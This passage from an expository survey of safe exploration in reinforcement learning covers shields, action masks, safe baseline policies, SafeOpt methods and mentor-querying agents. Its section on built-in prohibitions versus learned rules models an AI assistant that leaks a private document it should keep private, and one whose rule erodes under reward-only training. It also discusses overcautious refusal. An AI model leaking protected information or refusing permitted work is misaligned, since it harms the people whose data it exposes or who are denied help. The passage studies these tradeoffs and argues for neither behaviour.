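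Incomplete evidence can also be useful. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* simulates a machine with a fault in one of eight components. The controller can inspect one component at a time, and after 36 rounds it must start protecting every component it still suspects, which cuts output in proportion. On average it narrowed the suspects to 3.6, and it identified the faulty component in only 11% of trials. Still, it earned 0.39 per round over the whole run, compared with 0.16 for a controller that kept protecting all eight and 1 for one that knew where the fault was. It never cleared the faulty component in 100,000 trials.

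### When staying safe is informative

In the same paper's braking example, a strict safety limit reduces the learner's reward very little in the long run. A vehicle repeatedly drives towards a wall from the same distance and brakes as hard as it can, and its reward is higher the faster it was going at the start. The controller has only a range for the strength of the brakes, from 0.5 to 1.5. If the distance is 1 and the true strength is 1, a controller set for the weakest brakes in that range starts at speed 1, while one set for the true strength starts at about 1.41.

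Braking hard keeps the vehicle safe and also shows how strong the brakes are. The test uses nothing up, so the controller can repeat it as often as needed. The controller calculates a range that almost certainly contains the true brake strength, then chooses the speed that would be safe at the bottom of that range. As the range narrows, the vehicle speeds up. After *T* runs, regret is at most proportional to √(*T* log *T*), which is about 206 for 5,000 runs if we ignore constants. A controller that always assumed the worst would lose about 2,070. In 20,000 simulated sequences of 5,000 runs, the learning controller never hit the wall, and the proof shows that the chance of any collision in a sequence is no more than 1 in 25 million.

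The safety margin matters even after plenty of data. If the controller used its best estimate without the margin, it would drive too fast half the time, since the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. More data would make the collisions gentler but not rarer. By the eleventh run, the chance of at least one collision would be about 82%.

A safety limit can even speed up learning. In *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Schiffer and Janson (2024) show that when a controller must keep a single quantity, such as a room's temperature, inside a safe range, enforcing the limit provides "free exploration" if there is enough random disturbance. This is roughly because a controller that always heats in proportion to how cold the room is can't separate the effect of its heating from the room's own drift, since the two always change together.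 Near the limit it has to heat harder than usual, which breaks that proportion and lets it estimate both. In a second paper with the same main title, Schiffer and Janson (2025) prove regret of order √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors, even when the disturbances are small. This matches the best possible rate without a safety limit, but the result covers only one-dimensional systems in which the learner already knows the form of the equations, and the limit applies to the expected next temperature rather than the actual one.

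### Learning when to abstain

Few robots can be modeled as simply as a set of brakes, but most have some record of situations they handle well. Liaw and Plaut study a learner with a task policy that works in familiar situations and may do anything elsewhere. In each round, the learner faces a situation and either uses the policy or abstains. Abstaining is a safe fallback, an action known in advance to be safe. Its reward is always 0, and the learner doesn't find out what the policy would have done. Using the policy gives a reward of at most 1, but the loss can be arbitrarily large.

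The learner measures how unfamiliar a situation is by its distance from a fully familiar one. Liaw and Plaut assume that the policy's reward changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. This is a form of local generalization, the assumption that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one.

Standard algorithms for such problems begin by trying every action once, but here that single trial can have an infinite expected loss. Suppose the policy's reward is 1 minus the distance, and the chance that a situation lies at distance *r* or more is 1/*r*, for *r* of 1 or more. Half of all situations are then between 1 and 2, a quarter between 2 and 4, an eighth between 4 and 8, and so on. Each band is half as likely as the one before, but its distances are twice as large, so every band adds about the same amount to the average distance. Because there are infinitely many bands, the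 average distance is infinite, and so is the expected loss.

The infinite expected loss shouldn't be taken too literally, because real losses have some limit. If distances in this example could not exceed a million, the expected loss from the careless first action would be about 14. That is still a bad bet, since the action can earn at most 1.

Caution also fails when every situation is unfamiliar. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 rounds, every situation is at distance 1,000, and *L* is 1. The policy might work perfectly everywhere, or it might lose 999 each time. If both are equally likely, a learner that ever uses the policy has an expected regret of at least 499.5, and one that never uses it has an expected regret of 500. The problem is the same as in Heaven or Hell, except that distance replaces the permanent traps.

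Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm works as follows.

1. It draws a trusted region around the familiar situations, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of the number of rounds. For 500,000 rounds, the radius is about 13.
2. It always abstains outside the region.
3. It divides the region into small cells and uses the policy in each cell until the results show, with high confidence, that the policy does harm there. From then on it abstains in that cell.

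The learner therefore takes limited risks. With *L* at 1, no single action inside the region can lose much more than 13, and the learner can easily make up that loss over half a million rounds. Its regret is then sublinear as long as the situations come from one fixed distribution.

Liaw and Plaut tested the algorithm in simulations in which a single number described each situation. When very unfamiliar situations were common and the policy got worse with distance from familiar ones, a standard algorithm did terribly, but the cautious one learned where to act. When unfamiliar situations were rare, the standard algorithm also did well, so the extra caution wasn't necessary. When the policy worked everywhere, the caution was again unnecessary and reduced the learner's reward. With the distribution they used for the harder test, about 5% of situations fall outside the trusted region, so over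 500,000 rounds the cautious learner would give up a reward of roughly 24,000 by abstaining where it could safely have acted.

More seriously, the method scales badly with the number of features needed to describe a situation. With *n* features, regret is of order *T* to the power (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), times logarithmic factors.

| Features | Regret after a million rounds, without constants and logarithms | Average per round |
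|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 316,000 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 873,000 | 0.87 |

A learner that never acts loses at most 1 per round, so with 100 features the guarantee is hardly better than doing nothing. Including the logarithms weakens it further. With the other constants set to 1, the bound beats permanent abstention only after about 25 million rounds with one feature and about 10^20 with two. The simulations did much better than that, so the bound is clearly loose, but they used only one feature. A camera image has thousands, and a robot would need some way to reduce them to a few that track danger.

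The method would fail if those features were badly chosen. A learner that measures distance by how things look to a camera would place ice close to wet asphalt, inside the trusted region, and drive onto it. The algorithm also requires *L* in advance, and the model contains no permanent traps such as the canal.

### Can the learner sense danger from inside the safe region?

For a particular hazard, the most useful question is whether the learner can detect the danger while staying safe. The braking controller can, because every safe stop gives it a measurement of the brakes. The worn device's controller can detect it only until its headroom runs out, and the learner in *BOATS* gets no information about the second safe range while it stays inside the first.

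Ice usually passes the test, because a robot can try it slowly on level ground and a small slip uses nothing up. Flood water passes if the road slopes gently, because the robot can go in a few centimetres and back out. The scrap of paper fails because it may be the only print of a photograph, so the robot can only leave it where it is or ask a mentor.

Passing the test isn't always enough. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* points out that each danger may have its own safe experiment while no single safe sequence of actions covers them all. A learner may also discover that a better way of operating is safe but have no safe way to switch to it. For example, a robot might learn from a weather report that the far bank of a frozen canal is clear of ice but have no safe way to cross the canal.

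When a hazard fails the test, more patience won't help. People can fit a better sensor, accept a small chance of harm, or give the learner knowledge it couldn't have collected safely itself, such as a working policy with a known safety margin. Otherwise, the learner and the people it would have served have to do without whatever lies beyond the hazard.

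## Prior knowledge that lets a learner avoid harm

In Heaven or Hell, knowing one fact is enough to avoid harm. If a reliable map shows that Heaven is on the left, the learner can go left and avoid Hell. If the map is right only 90% of the time, a learner that follows it still has a 10% chance of ending up in Hell. Prior knowledge can therefore reduce the minimum risk of harm, but only as far as the knowledge is reliable.

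### Blocking dangerous actions

The most powerful knowledge a designer can supply is the exact safety limit and a model that shows which actions would break it. The learner's software can then block those actions. The simplest tool is an action mask, which sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scales up the others. Suppose a delivery robot's policy gives probability 0.5 to turning left towards a canal, 0.3 to going straight on and 0.2 to turning right. Masking the left turn raises the other two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, and learning continues as usual.

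A mask that looks only one step ahead would let the robot roll onto a steep icy ramp, because the robot breaks no limit until it is too late to stop. A shield deals with this by working backwards from the situations to avoid. For each situation, it calculates the lowest chance of a violation achievable by any later behaviour, and blocks actions that would make this chance too high. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a shield as a wrapper around the environment, built so that the learner cannot reach an unsafe state.

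If some risk is unavoidable, a shield can work with a budget. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set a permitted chance of violation and track how much of it is left. Say the robot has 5% left for a trip. Crossing a wet square leads to a slippery slope 10% of the time, where the lowest achievable risk is 30%, and otherwise to a pavement where it is 1%. The risk of crossing is then

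0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1% = 3.9%,

so the shield allows it. If the square led to the slope 20% of the time, the risk would be 6.8%. The robot could then cross at most about 69% of the time, provided that it otherwise took a detour with a risk of 1%, since this averages out at 5%.

Shields work well when the model of the environment is accurate. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to cross a slippery grid next to lava. With a shield computed from an exact model of the grid, the agent had only a few violations. Without the shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

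Outside a simulated grid, designers usually have to estimate the probabilities. If a robot crosses a square 100 times without slipping, the observed rate is zero, but a standard 95% confidence interval still includes risks of up to 3.6%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found that shields built on observed rates often missed the safety threshold when data were scarce. Their own shield assumes the worst value in each interval, and it met the threshold in small test environments such as a version of Pac-Man. The tests measured safety over only 15 episodes at a time, so the proof is better evidence than the experiments. With little data, the shield's caution reduced the learner's reward, and in one environment the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the threshold.

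More data narrow the intervals but can never prove that a slip is impossible. To rule one out, the designer has to assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability, as Castellano and colleagues did. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collected their data from a simulator, taking between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every situation. Collecting those samples on real ice would involve the falls that the shield is supposed to prevent.

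A shield can also learn its model during training. In most of the environments in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a shield led to about as many violations as one with the true model. The guarantees are weaker, though. The guarantee in *ProSh* (2025), for instance, depends on the accuracy of a learned risk estimate, and such estimates tend to be least accurate early in training.

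Even a perfect rule fails if the software misreads the situation. A ban on driving over ice won't protect a robot that mistakes ice for wet asphalt. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that hand-written masks require complete knowledge of the environment's states, which may be impossible to specify when the input is an image. They therefore train a network to recognize which rules apply, using labels that record whether each past action broke a constraint. This greatly reduced violations but did not eliminate them, and the network needed examples of violations to learn from. Such violations are harmless in a Sudoku puzzle, one of their test tasks, but could cause harm when a robot is driving on a ramp.

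### One safe policy with room to spare

Designers who can't list every danger may still know one safe way to behave. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a driving controller with conservative hand-written rules and strict speed limits. The slack of such a policy is the margin by which it stays inside the safety limit. If the limit is an average of two scuffs per shift and the policy averages one, the slack is one scuff per shift.

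*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves that a learner can avoid violations with high probability if it already knows one policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, and knows that cost. Over *K* episodes, the learner's regret grows like √*K*, and with probability at least 1 − δ every policy it uses has an expected cost within the limit. With earlier methods that had similar regret, the total excess over the limit also grew like √*K*.

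The algorithm assumes the best about rewards and the worst about costs:

1. It runs the safe policy and collects data. At this stage its cost estimates are so uncertain that, on worst-case assumptions, even the safe policy may appear to break the limit.
2. It continues until the worst-case estimate for the safe policy falls below the midpoint between that policy's known cost and the limit, or 1.5 scuffs in the example.
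3. From then on, it considers every policy whose worst-case cost is within the limit, and uses the one that might earn the most.

Slack pays for the exploration. Suppose the robot wants to try a new policy that might cause as many as five scuffs per shift. It can toss a weighted coin before each shift and use the safe policy with probability

(5 − 2) / (5 − 1) = 0.75.

The expected number of scuffs is then at most 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2, exactly the limit. Once the data show that the new policy causes at most three scuffs, the robot needs the safe policy only half the time, and once that bound falls to two, it no longer needs the safe policy. If the safe policy averaged 1.5 scuffs, leaving less room under the limit, the robot could at first try the new one in only about 14% of shifts, instead of 25%.

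Liu and colleagues use this mixture as a step in their proof, while in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* the algorithm picks one of the two policies at random before each episode. "Zero violation" then means that the expected harm, averaged over that random choice, stays within the limit. In the quarter of shifts when the robot uses the new policy, the expected number of scuffs may be five, well over the limit. Like any limit on an average, this is acceptable for scuffs but not for drowned robots or injured children.

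The guarantee can also take a very long time to become useful. With ten situations, four actions, ten steps per episode and a slack of 1, the learner may have to run only the safe policy for up to about 40 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. At Ohio State's 1,500 deliveries a day, that would take 73 years. Halving the slack quadruples this upper bound. The real figure could be far lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

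A wrong figure for the slack is dangerous. If the "safe" policy really averages three scuffs, it exceeds the limit, and every mixture that relies on it may too.

### When nobody can name the safe policy

Liu and colleagues also consider a learner that knows a safe policy exists and how far that policy stays below the cost limit, but doesn't know the policy itself. Their algorithm starts with a stricter limit than the real one and gradually relaxes it, while raising the penalty for costs whenever they are too high. Regret still grows like √*K*, and the total excess over the limit stays below a constant however long the algorithm runs.

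The constant can be very large, though. In the example with ten situations, the bound allows at least as much total violation as breaking the limit by the largest possible amount in each of the first 40 million episodes. Liu and colleagues also let safe episodes cancel unsafe ones, so a shift with three expected scuffs and a shift with one would add up to no excess.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* doesn't allow this cancelling, and it extends the results to learners with several goals, such as speed and low energy use. For these learners, finding the best trade-offs and then discarding the unsafe ones can miss the best safe policy. For example, an unsafe policy might make ten deliveries on five units of energy, while the best safe policy makes eight on six. The safe policy is worse on both counts, so it would never appear among the best trade-offs.

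If the learner knows a safe policy and how far that policy stays within the limits, every policy it runs stays within them with high probability, and the gap to the best safe trade-off shrinks at a rate of 1/√*T* over *T* episodes. One version explores without knowing which goals matter most, and can then calculate a policy for any set of priorities without further trials. For example, a robot's owner who later decides to save energy doesn't have to make the robot explore again.

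A learner that knows a safe policy but not its costs can measure them by running the policy, which is safe. With one limit on a single step, a slack of 0.1, a million episodes and a 5% chance of failure, this takes at most about 14,600 episodes. If the learner doesn't know a safe policy either, it has to search for one in the estimation phase mentioned earlier. That phase is short only compared with an unlimited run. In the ten-situation example, the upper bound on its length is around four million episodes, again leaving out constants and logarithms. Under the theorem, the learner could still exceed the limit by the largest possible amount in every one of those episodes.

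### Handing over in the middle of a run

A learner can make better use of a safe policy by deciding partway through whether to hand over to it, instead of tossing a coin beforehand. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), the learner tries something new, but before each action it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking that action and then following the safe policy. Suppose the budget is ten and the cost so far is three. If the forecast is five, the total is eight and the learner goes ahead. If the forecast is eight, the total is eleven and the safe policy takes over.

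Wendl and colleagues tested this on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres to a goal. The safe policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. After training on the real car, the learner earned roughly twice the reward of that policy, and its average safety penalty stayed within the limit throughout. They repeated the experiment five times.

The proof assumes that the safe policy stays safe under every plausible version of the car's behaviour, and that somebody knows how sharply the car's motion, rewards and costs can change between similar situations. The safe policy must also handle situations it would never have reached by itself. A controller that brakes reliably from 5 km/h is a poor backup for a learner that has reached 15 km/h. The car was also reset after each attempt, and Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets as an open problem.

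### Working outwards from a safe setting

Sometimes people know of only one safe setting, such as a particular speed or dose. To explore beyond it safely, the learner must also know how quickly safety can change as the setting changes. This is a quantitative form of local generalization, and it is the basis of a family of methods named after the SafeOpt algorithm.

Suppose a robot must find out how fast it can safely drive on packed snow. At each test speed it makes an emergency stop in front of a marked line, and the remaining distance to the line is its safety margin. Its operators know that 3 km/h is safe, that each extra km/h reduces the margin by at most 1 metre, and that the measurements are accurate to within 0.2 metres.

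At 3 km/h the robot stops 2.0 metres short of the line. The true margin is at least 1.8 metres, so every speed up to 4.8 km/h must be safe. The robot then tries 4.8 km/h and stops 1.0 metre short. The true margin there is at least 0.8 metres, so the safe range extends to 5.6 km/h. If it stops 0.5 metres short at that speed, the range extends to 5.9 km/h. The steps get smaller as the robot approaches the limit.

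The robot's safety and how far it can raise its speed both depend on the figure of 1 metre. If an extra km/h can actually reduce the margin by 3 metres, the margin might run out at 3.6 km/h, and the test at 4.8 could take the robot over the line. If the operators cautiously assume 10 metres, the first test extends the range only to 3.18 km/h. A robot that can change speed only in steps of 0.5 km/h would then be stuck at 3.

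In practice, SafeOpt-type methods usually replace the straight-line rule with a statistical model of the whole curve. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), a paper on tuning robots automatically, proves that every setting tested is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof requires a limit on the curve's norm, a measure of how much the curve varies overall. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), setting this limit too low easily leads to safety violations, while setting it too high can leave the method stuck.

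A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), argues that engineers currently can't derive this limit from ordinary engineering knowledge, so methods that depend on it can't guarantee safety in practice. It describes an alternative that decides what is safe using only a maximum slope and a maximum measurement error, as in the snow example. This is more realistic because an engineer can often work out a maximum slope from a machine's mechanics but would struggle to say anything about the norm of an unknown function.

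Another option is to estimate the norm as the data come in, as *PACSBO* (2024) does. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately estimates it on the high side. In a small example, this method explored safely, while SafeOpt was either too cautious or tested unsafe settings, depending on the norm it was given. But the estimate still depends on assumptions about places where the learner has not been, because gradual change in the places it has explored doesn't rule out an abrupt change elsewhere.

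### Knowing the way back

A learner may know even less, and have only an idea of which actions it can undo. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observe that a beginner with a model helicopter stays low enough to land safely by switching it off, and that a sensible skier avoids a valley with no lift out. They accordingly define exploration as safe if, whenever someone stops it, the learner can return to its starting point with at least some chosen probability, such as 95%.

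Moldovan and Abbeel show that giving the learner a list of places from which it can return is not enough, because safety depends on the whole policy, including how often the learner does something. Under a 95% standard, a robot may make one crossing that has a 1% chance of stranding it, but not ten, because the chance of being stranded would then be nearly 10%.

A way back is also not enough if the learner can't identify it. Suppose a robot crosses a bridge that locks behind it and then reaches two paths. One leads home and the other ends in a bog, but nothing shows which is which, so the robot has only a 50% chance of choosing the path home.

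Average predictions are misleading here too, as they were in the choice between a short crossing and a detour. If a gate either always opens or never does, with equal probability, a model that averages the two possibilities gives a 50% chance of success on every attempt, so at least one of ten attempts seems 99.9% certain to work. The true chance of getting through is 50%, however often the robot tries.

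Deciding exactly whether any safe policy exists is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), so Moldovan and Abbeel use an approximation. It may rule out some safe routes, but it never admits an unsafe one as long as the learner's beliefs about the world are right. In simulations that included Martian terrain, their method explored better than standard methods, which tend to get permanently stuck. It could handle grids of up to 50 by 100 squares.

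They also find that safe exploration usually requires beliefs that link one place to another, so that a robot can learn about a long steep slope from a short one near home.

This kind of knowledge protects against catastrophe only in a narrow sense, by preserving the learner's own options. It does much less to protect other people. A robot that knocks someone over and then drives home without trouble still fully meets Moldovan and Abbeel's standard.

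### Built-in prohibitions and learned rules

A designer who knows a rule can build it in as a prohibition or let the system learn it from people's reactions. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) compare the two approaches in *Alignment by Socialization*. In their model, many copies of an AI agent face the same choice between finishing a task and observing a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant could finish its task by sharing a document it should keep private. After each choice, the copies that took the action people rewarded are reproduced, and the rest disappear.

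The learned rule works by counting. If people never approve of sharing the document, an agent that starts with no opinion shares it with probability 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* occasions. This is 50% at the start, about 1% after 100 occasions and 0.1% after 1,000, but it never reaches zero. The expected number of violations therefore keeps growing slowly, reaching 4.5 after 139 occasions and about 13 after a million.

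A designer can speed this up by starting the agent as if it had already seen many occasions that support the rule. A prohibition is the extreme case, where the agent starts as if it had seen infinitely many. Brennan and colleagues calculated how well each choice would perform over 139 occasions, both when the rule is right and when people want the document shared 5% of the time.

| Imagined occasions supporting the rule | Average violations per copy, if the rule is right | Chance that 100 copies have no violations, if the rule is right | Chance that 100 copies survive, if the rule is wrong |
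|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | Under 0.01% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.87 | Under 0.01% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00014 | 98.6% | 0.1% |
| Infinitely many (a prohibition) | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

The third column matters if a single violation would lead a regulator or operator to shut everything down. A rule that rarely fails in one copy can still be likely to fail in at least one of 100 copies.

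The last column makes prohibitions look worse than they probably are. In the basic model, a deployment dies out if every copy refuses on an occasion when people wanted the document shared. A real assistant that refused would usually just annoy someone. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on this assumption. If refusing has milder consequences, always obeying the rule can be best even when the rule is occasionally wrong. An agent can then obey strictly and make exceptions only once the evidence for them passes some threshold.

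That compromise works because the agent in the model finds out what people wanted even when it refused. This is realistic for a document, since a colleague who needed it will complain. But a robot banned from frozen surfaces gets no evidence that some of them are gritted and safe to cross, so a person has to notice the mistake and change the rule.

Further training can also weaken learned rules. Suppose an agent has had 100 lessons in keeping the document private and is then trained with rewards only for finished tasks. In the model, a violation becomes more likely than not within 12 rounds of this training, and after 100 rounds the agent shares the document at least half the time. The training does not affect a prohibition, which is a serious point in favour of using prohibitions in a deployed system that keeps learning, since its later rewards may not reflect the rule at all.

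It seems sensible, then, to prohibit the few actions that are clearly wrong and cause irreparable harm, and to let the system learn about the rest. Brennan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Prohibiting a delivery robot from entering the canal barely restricts it, but prohibiting it from crossing any unfamiliar surface would make it as overcautious as the robot that refuses to cross wet leaves.

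### Where the knowledge comes from

Much of the knowledge that lets a new robot avoid harm comes from harm that has already happened. Serve Robotics has a rule about slowing down near bus shelters because one of its robots crashed through one. Training the mask that Han and colleagues use requires examples of broken constraints, and the data behind a shield or a safe policy may come from earlier machines that learned by failing.

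Even so, learning from past harm can greatly reduce the total. In the earlier example, a learner causes ten harms while sorting 100 unrelated actions into safe and harmful. If 1,000 robots each did this alone, they would cause 10,000 harms, but if one robot did it and shared the results, there would be only ten. This reduction depends on companies sharing what they learn, and they have commercial reasons not to.

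A learner can get some knowledge of danger without an accident. The race car's safe policy, for example, came from physics, and a robot that has never been near a canal can find one on a map. Engineers can use a test rig to measure how well a tyre grips ice, with nobody in the way. People can also demonstrate safe behaviour to a learner. In a simulator, the learner can fail without hurting anyone, though this helps only if the simulator resembles the real world closely enough.

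Accident records contain only dangers that somebody has already met and reported, and they can go out of date when conditions change. The operators of a delivery robot in a warm city could measure the slack of its driving policy exactly over thousands of deliveries and still learn very little from that figure about the first icy pavement.

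## Human help that lets a learner avoid harm

A robot facing its first icy pavement can learn about ice without slipping if it can ask someone who has experience with ice before it moves. But nobody can answer a question at every step, so the robot also has to work out when to ask.

### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a simple version of this problem in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step the agent observes a situation, then either picks an action itself or queries a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that there hasn't been one already. The agent tries to maximize the product of these chances,

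μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

which is the probability of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe.

Regret here is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want total regret to approach zero as runs get longer, with the agent's settings chosen to suit the length of the run. They also want the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero. Sublinear regret would be too weak a goal, because the difference between two probabilities can never exceed 1, so every agent would meet it.

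The agent never sees its payoffs, because in reality nobody observes the probability of a catastrophe, only whether one happened. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply an answer from one situation to another. This is where local generalization comes in. If *m*(*x*) is the mentor's action in situation *x*, the assumption is that

|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x′*))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x′*).

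If the agent copies what the mentor did in a different situation, the extra risk is at most *L* times the distance between the two situations. For example, if *L* is 1 and the distance is 0.01, the extra risk is at most one percentage point.

### Why occasional questions are not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps cannot avoid catastrophe in general. Its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the run gets longer, which means the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This is true even if the agent knows *L* and the full list of situations in advance.

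The proof represents each situation as a number between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many sections, say 10,000. A separate coin toss decides which of two actions is right in each section, so an answer about one section gives no information about the others. Both actions carry no risk at a section's edges. Towards the middle, the wrong action becomes riskier as fast as local generalization allows. With *L* at 1, its risk peaks at 1 in 20,000 and averages 1 in 40,000.

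Now suppose the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It knows the right action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the other 9,000, where it is wrong half the time. Its risks add up to

1,000,000 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 1/40,000 = 11.25,

so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections has to suit the number of questions. With only 100 sections, the agent could ask about each one. With a million, each mistake would be so mild that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The proof therefore uses a number between the two. Such a number always exists in a long enough run if the share of steps spent on questions shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer. The result is less bleak in shorter runs. If an agent asks 100,000 questions in a million steps, even the worst choice of sections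 gives only about a 27% chance of catastrophe.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

The proof relies on a mentor whose rule can switch between actions at any point, but most experts follow simpler rules. Suppose the mentor crosses a surface whenever a grip sensor reads above some fixed number. If the mentor crosses at a reading of 0.4, the agent can infer that the mentor would also cross at any higher reading.

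Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. It is 1 for the grip rule, because no rule of that kind accepts the lower of two readings and refuses the higher. For the rules in the impossibility proof, it equals the number of sections. Plaut and colleagues also assume that the situations are somewhat random. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, their proof needs a stricter condition, which even the grip rule fails.

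For a choice between two actions, their algorithm works as follows.

1. The agent keeps a weighted list of candidate policies. On a random share of steps it asks the mentor, then lowers the weight of every candidate that disagreed with the answer.
2. On the other steps, it picks a candidate according to the weights and looks at the action that candidate proposes.
3. It finds the most similar situation on record in which the mentor took that action. If even this one is too different, the agent asks the mentor and records the answer.
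4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The first two parts limit how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the third limits how much each mistake can add to the chance of catastrophe. If one number describes each situation and the run lasts a million steps, the agent asks at random on 10% of steps and treats anything within a distance of 0.0001 as familiar. It makes about 100 mistakes. With *L* at 1, each adds at most 0.0001 to the chance of catastrophe, so together they add at most about 0.01.

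The table gives the same calculation for situations that take more numbers to describe, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing a situation | Distance that counts as familiar | Mistakes in a million steps | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 16 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 2 | 0.5 | 720,000 |

In general, for *n* numbers, regret is of order *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 1)) and the number of questions is of order *T*^((4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2)). With ten numbers, the agent asks on 72% of steps and can still be 50 percentage points more likely than its mentor to cause a catastrophe. It makes only about two mistakes, but each may carry a 27% risk because situations that count as familiar can be so different. Reducing regret to 0.01 would take a run of 10^42 steps.

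The logarithms make this worse. If we include them and set the other constants to 1, the bound allows a question at every step, even with one number, until the run reaches about 40 million steps. This is a worst-case bound, so a real learner might ask far fewer questions.

Whether 100,000 questions is too many depends on how fast they come. Suppose the Ohio State fleet, which makes 1,500 deliveries a day, faced one risky decision per delivery. A million decisions would take about 22 months, and the robots would ask 150 questions a day, which a small team could answer. But a robot that makes a decision every second would reach a million in less than 12 days of driving. It would ask a question every ten seconds, which is close to constant supervision. The method suits slow, infrequent decisions that depend on very few numbers rather than on a camera image.

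### When actions have lasting effects

In this first model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to an agent that must also earn reward, in a world where actions can have permanent effects and nobody resets the agent. In Heaven or Hell, for instance, the agent asks the mentor before its first move because no situation is familiar yet.

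Regret and the number of questions are now both of order *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), which is sublinear. Over a million steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms, each comes to about 32,000 when *n* is 1 and 534,000 when *n* is 10. The average regret per step is then about 0.03 in the first case and 0.53 in the second, where an agent can earn at most 1 per step.

In a surprising part of the proof, Plaut and colleagues show that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in their earlier sense will also get almost as much reward as the mentor. In one particular world, a robot could avoid catastrophe by staying in its depot, and get little reward. But the agent never sees its payoffs, so its guarantee has to hold for every possible meaning of "catastrophe" at once, including drifting away from the situations the mentor would be in. An agent that avoids this ends up in much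 the same situations as the mentor, does much the same things there and gets much the same reward.

The agent is therefore a careful imitator, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will ever do better than its mentor. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It takes a lot of computation, and it must measure the distance between situations perfectly and observe everything relevant. It also starts with no data, and they expect that a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks.

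### Learners that can outperform their mentors

Cohen and colleagues proved that agents that try everything end up destroyed or incapacitated. They then proposed Mentee, an agent that learns from a mentor and can surpass it. Mentee starts with a range of hypotheses about the world and about the mentor's policy. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn if the mentor took over for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action it expects to earn the most reward.

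Mentee has only a finite amount to learn, so its chance of handing control to the mentor falls to zero. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, but the theorem doesn't show how long this takes.

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee in a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps and earned more than both the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves and fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is safe if the mentor is safe, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalizes badly from what it has seen.

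Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) address that weakness in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Their agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it believe that a reward of −*L* is also possible, where *L* is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes it has little to gain and much to lose by trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected average reward, with later rewards discounted, falls to −1 or below.

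Suppose *L* is 99, and the agent thinks there is a 2% chance that it has just done something that will bring −99 forever. Its expected reward is then at most

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 99 = −1,

so a mentor takes over. If *L* is 999, a 0.2% chance is enough.

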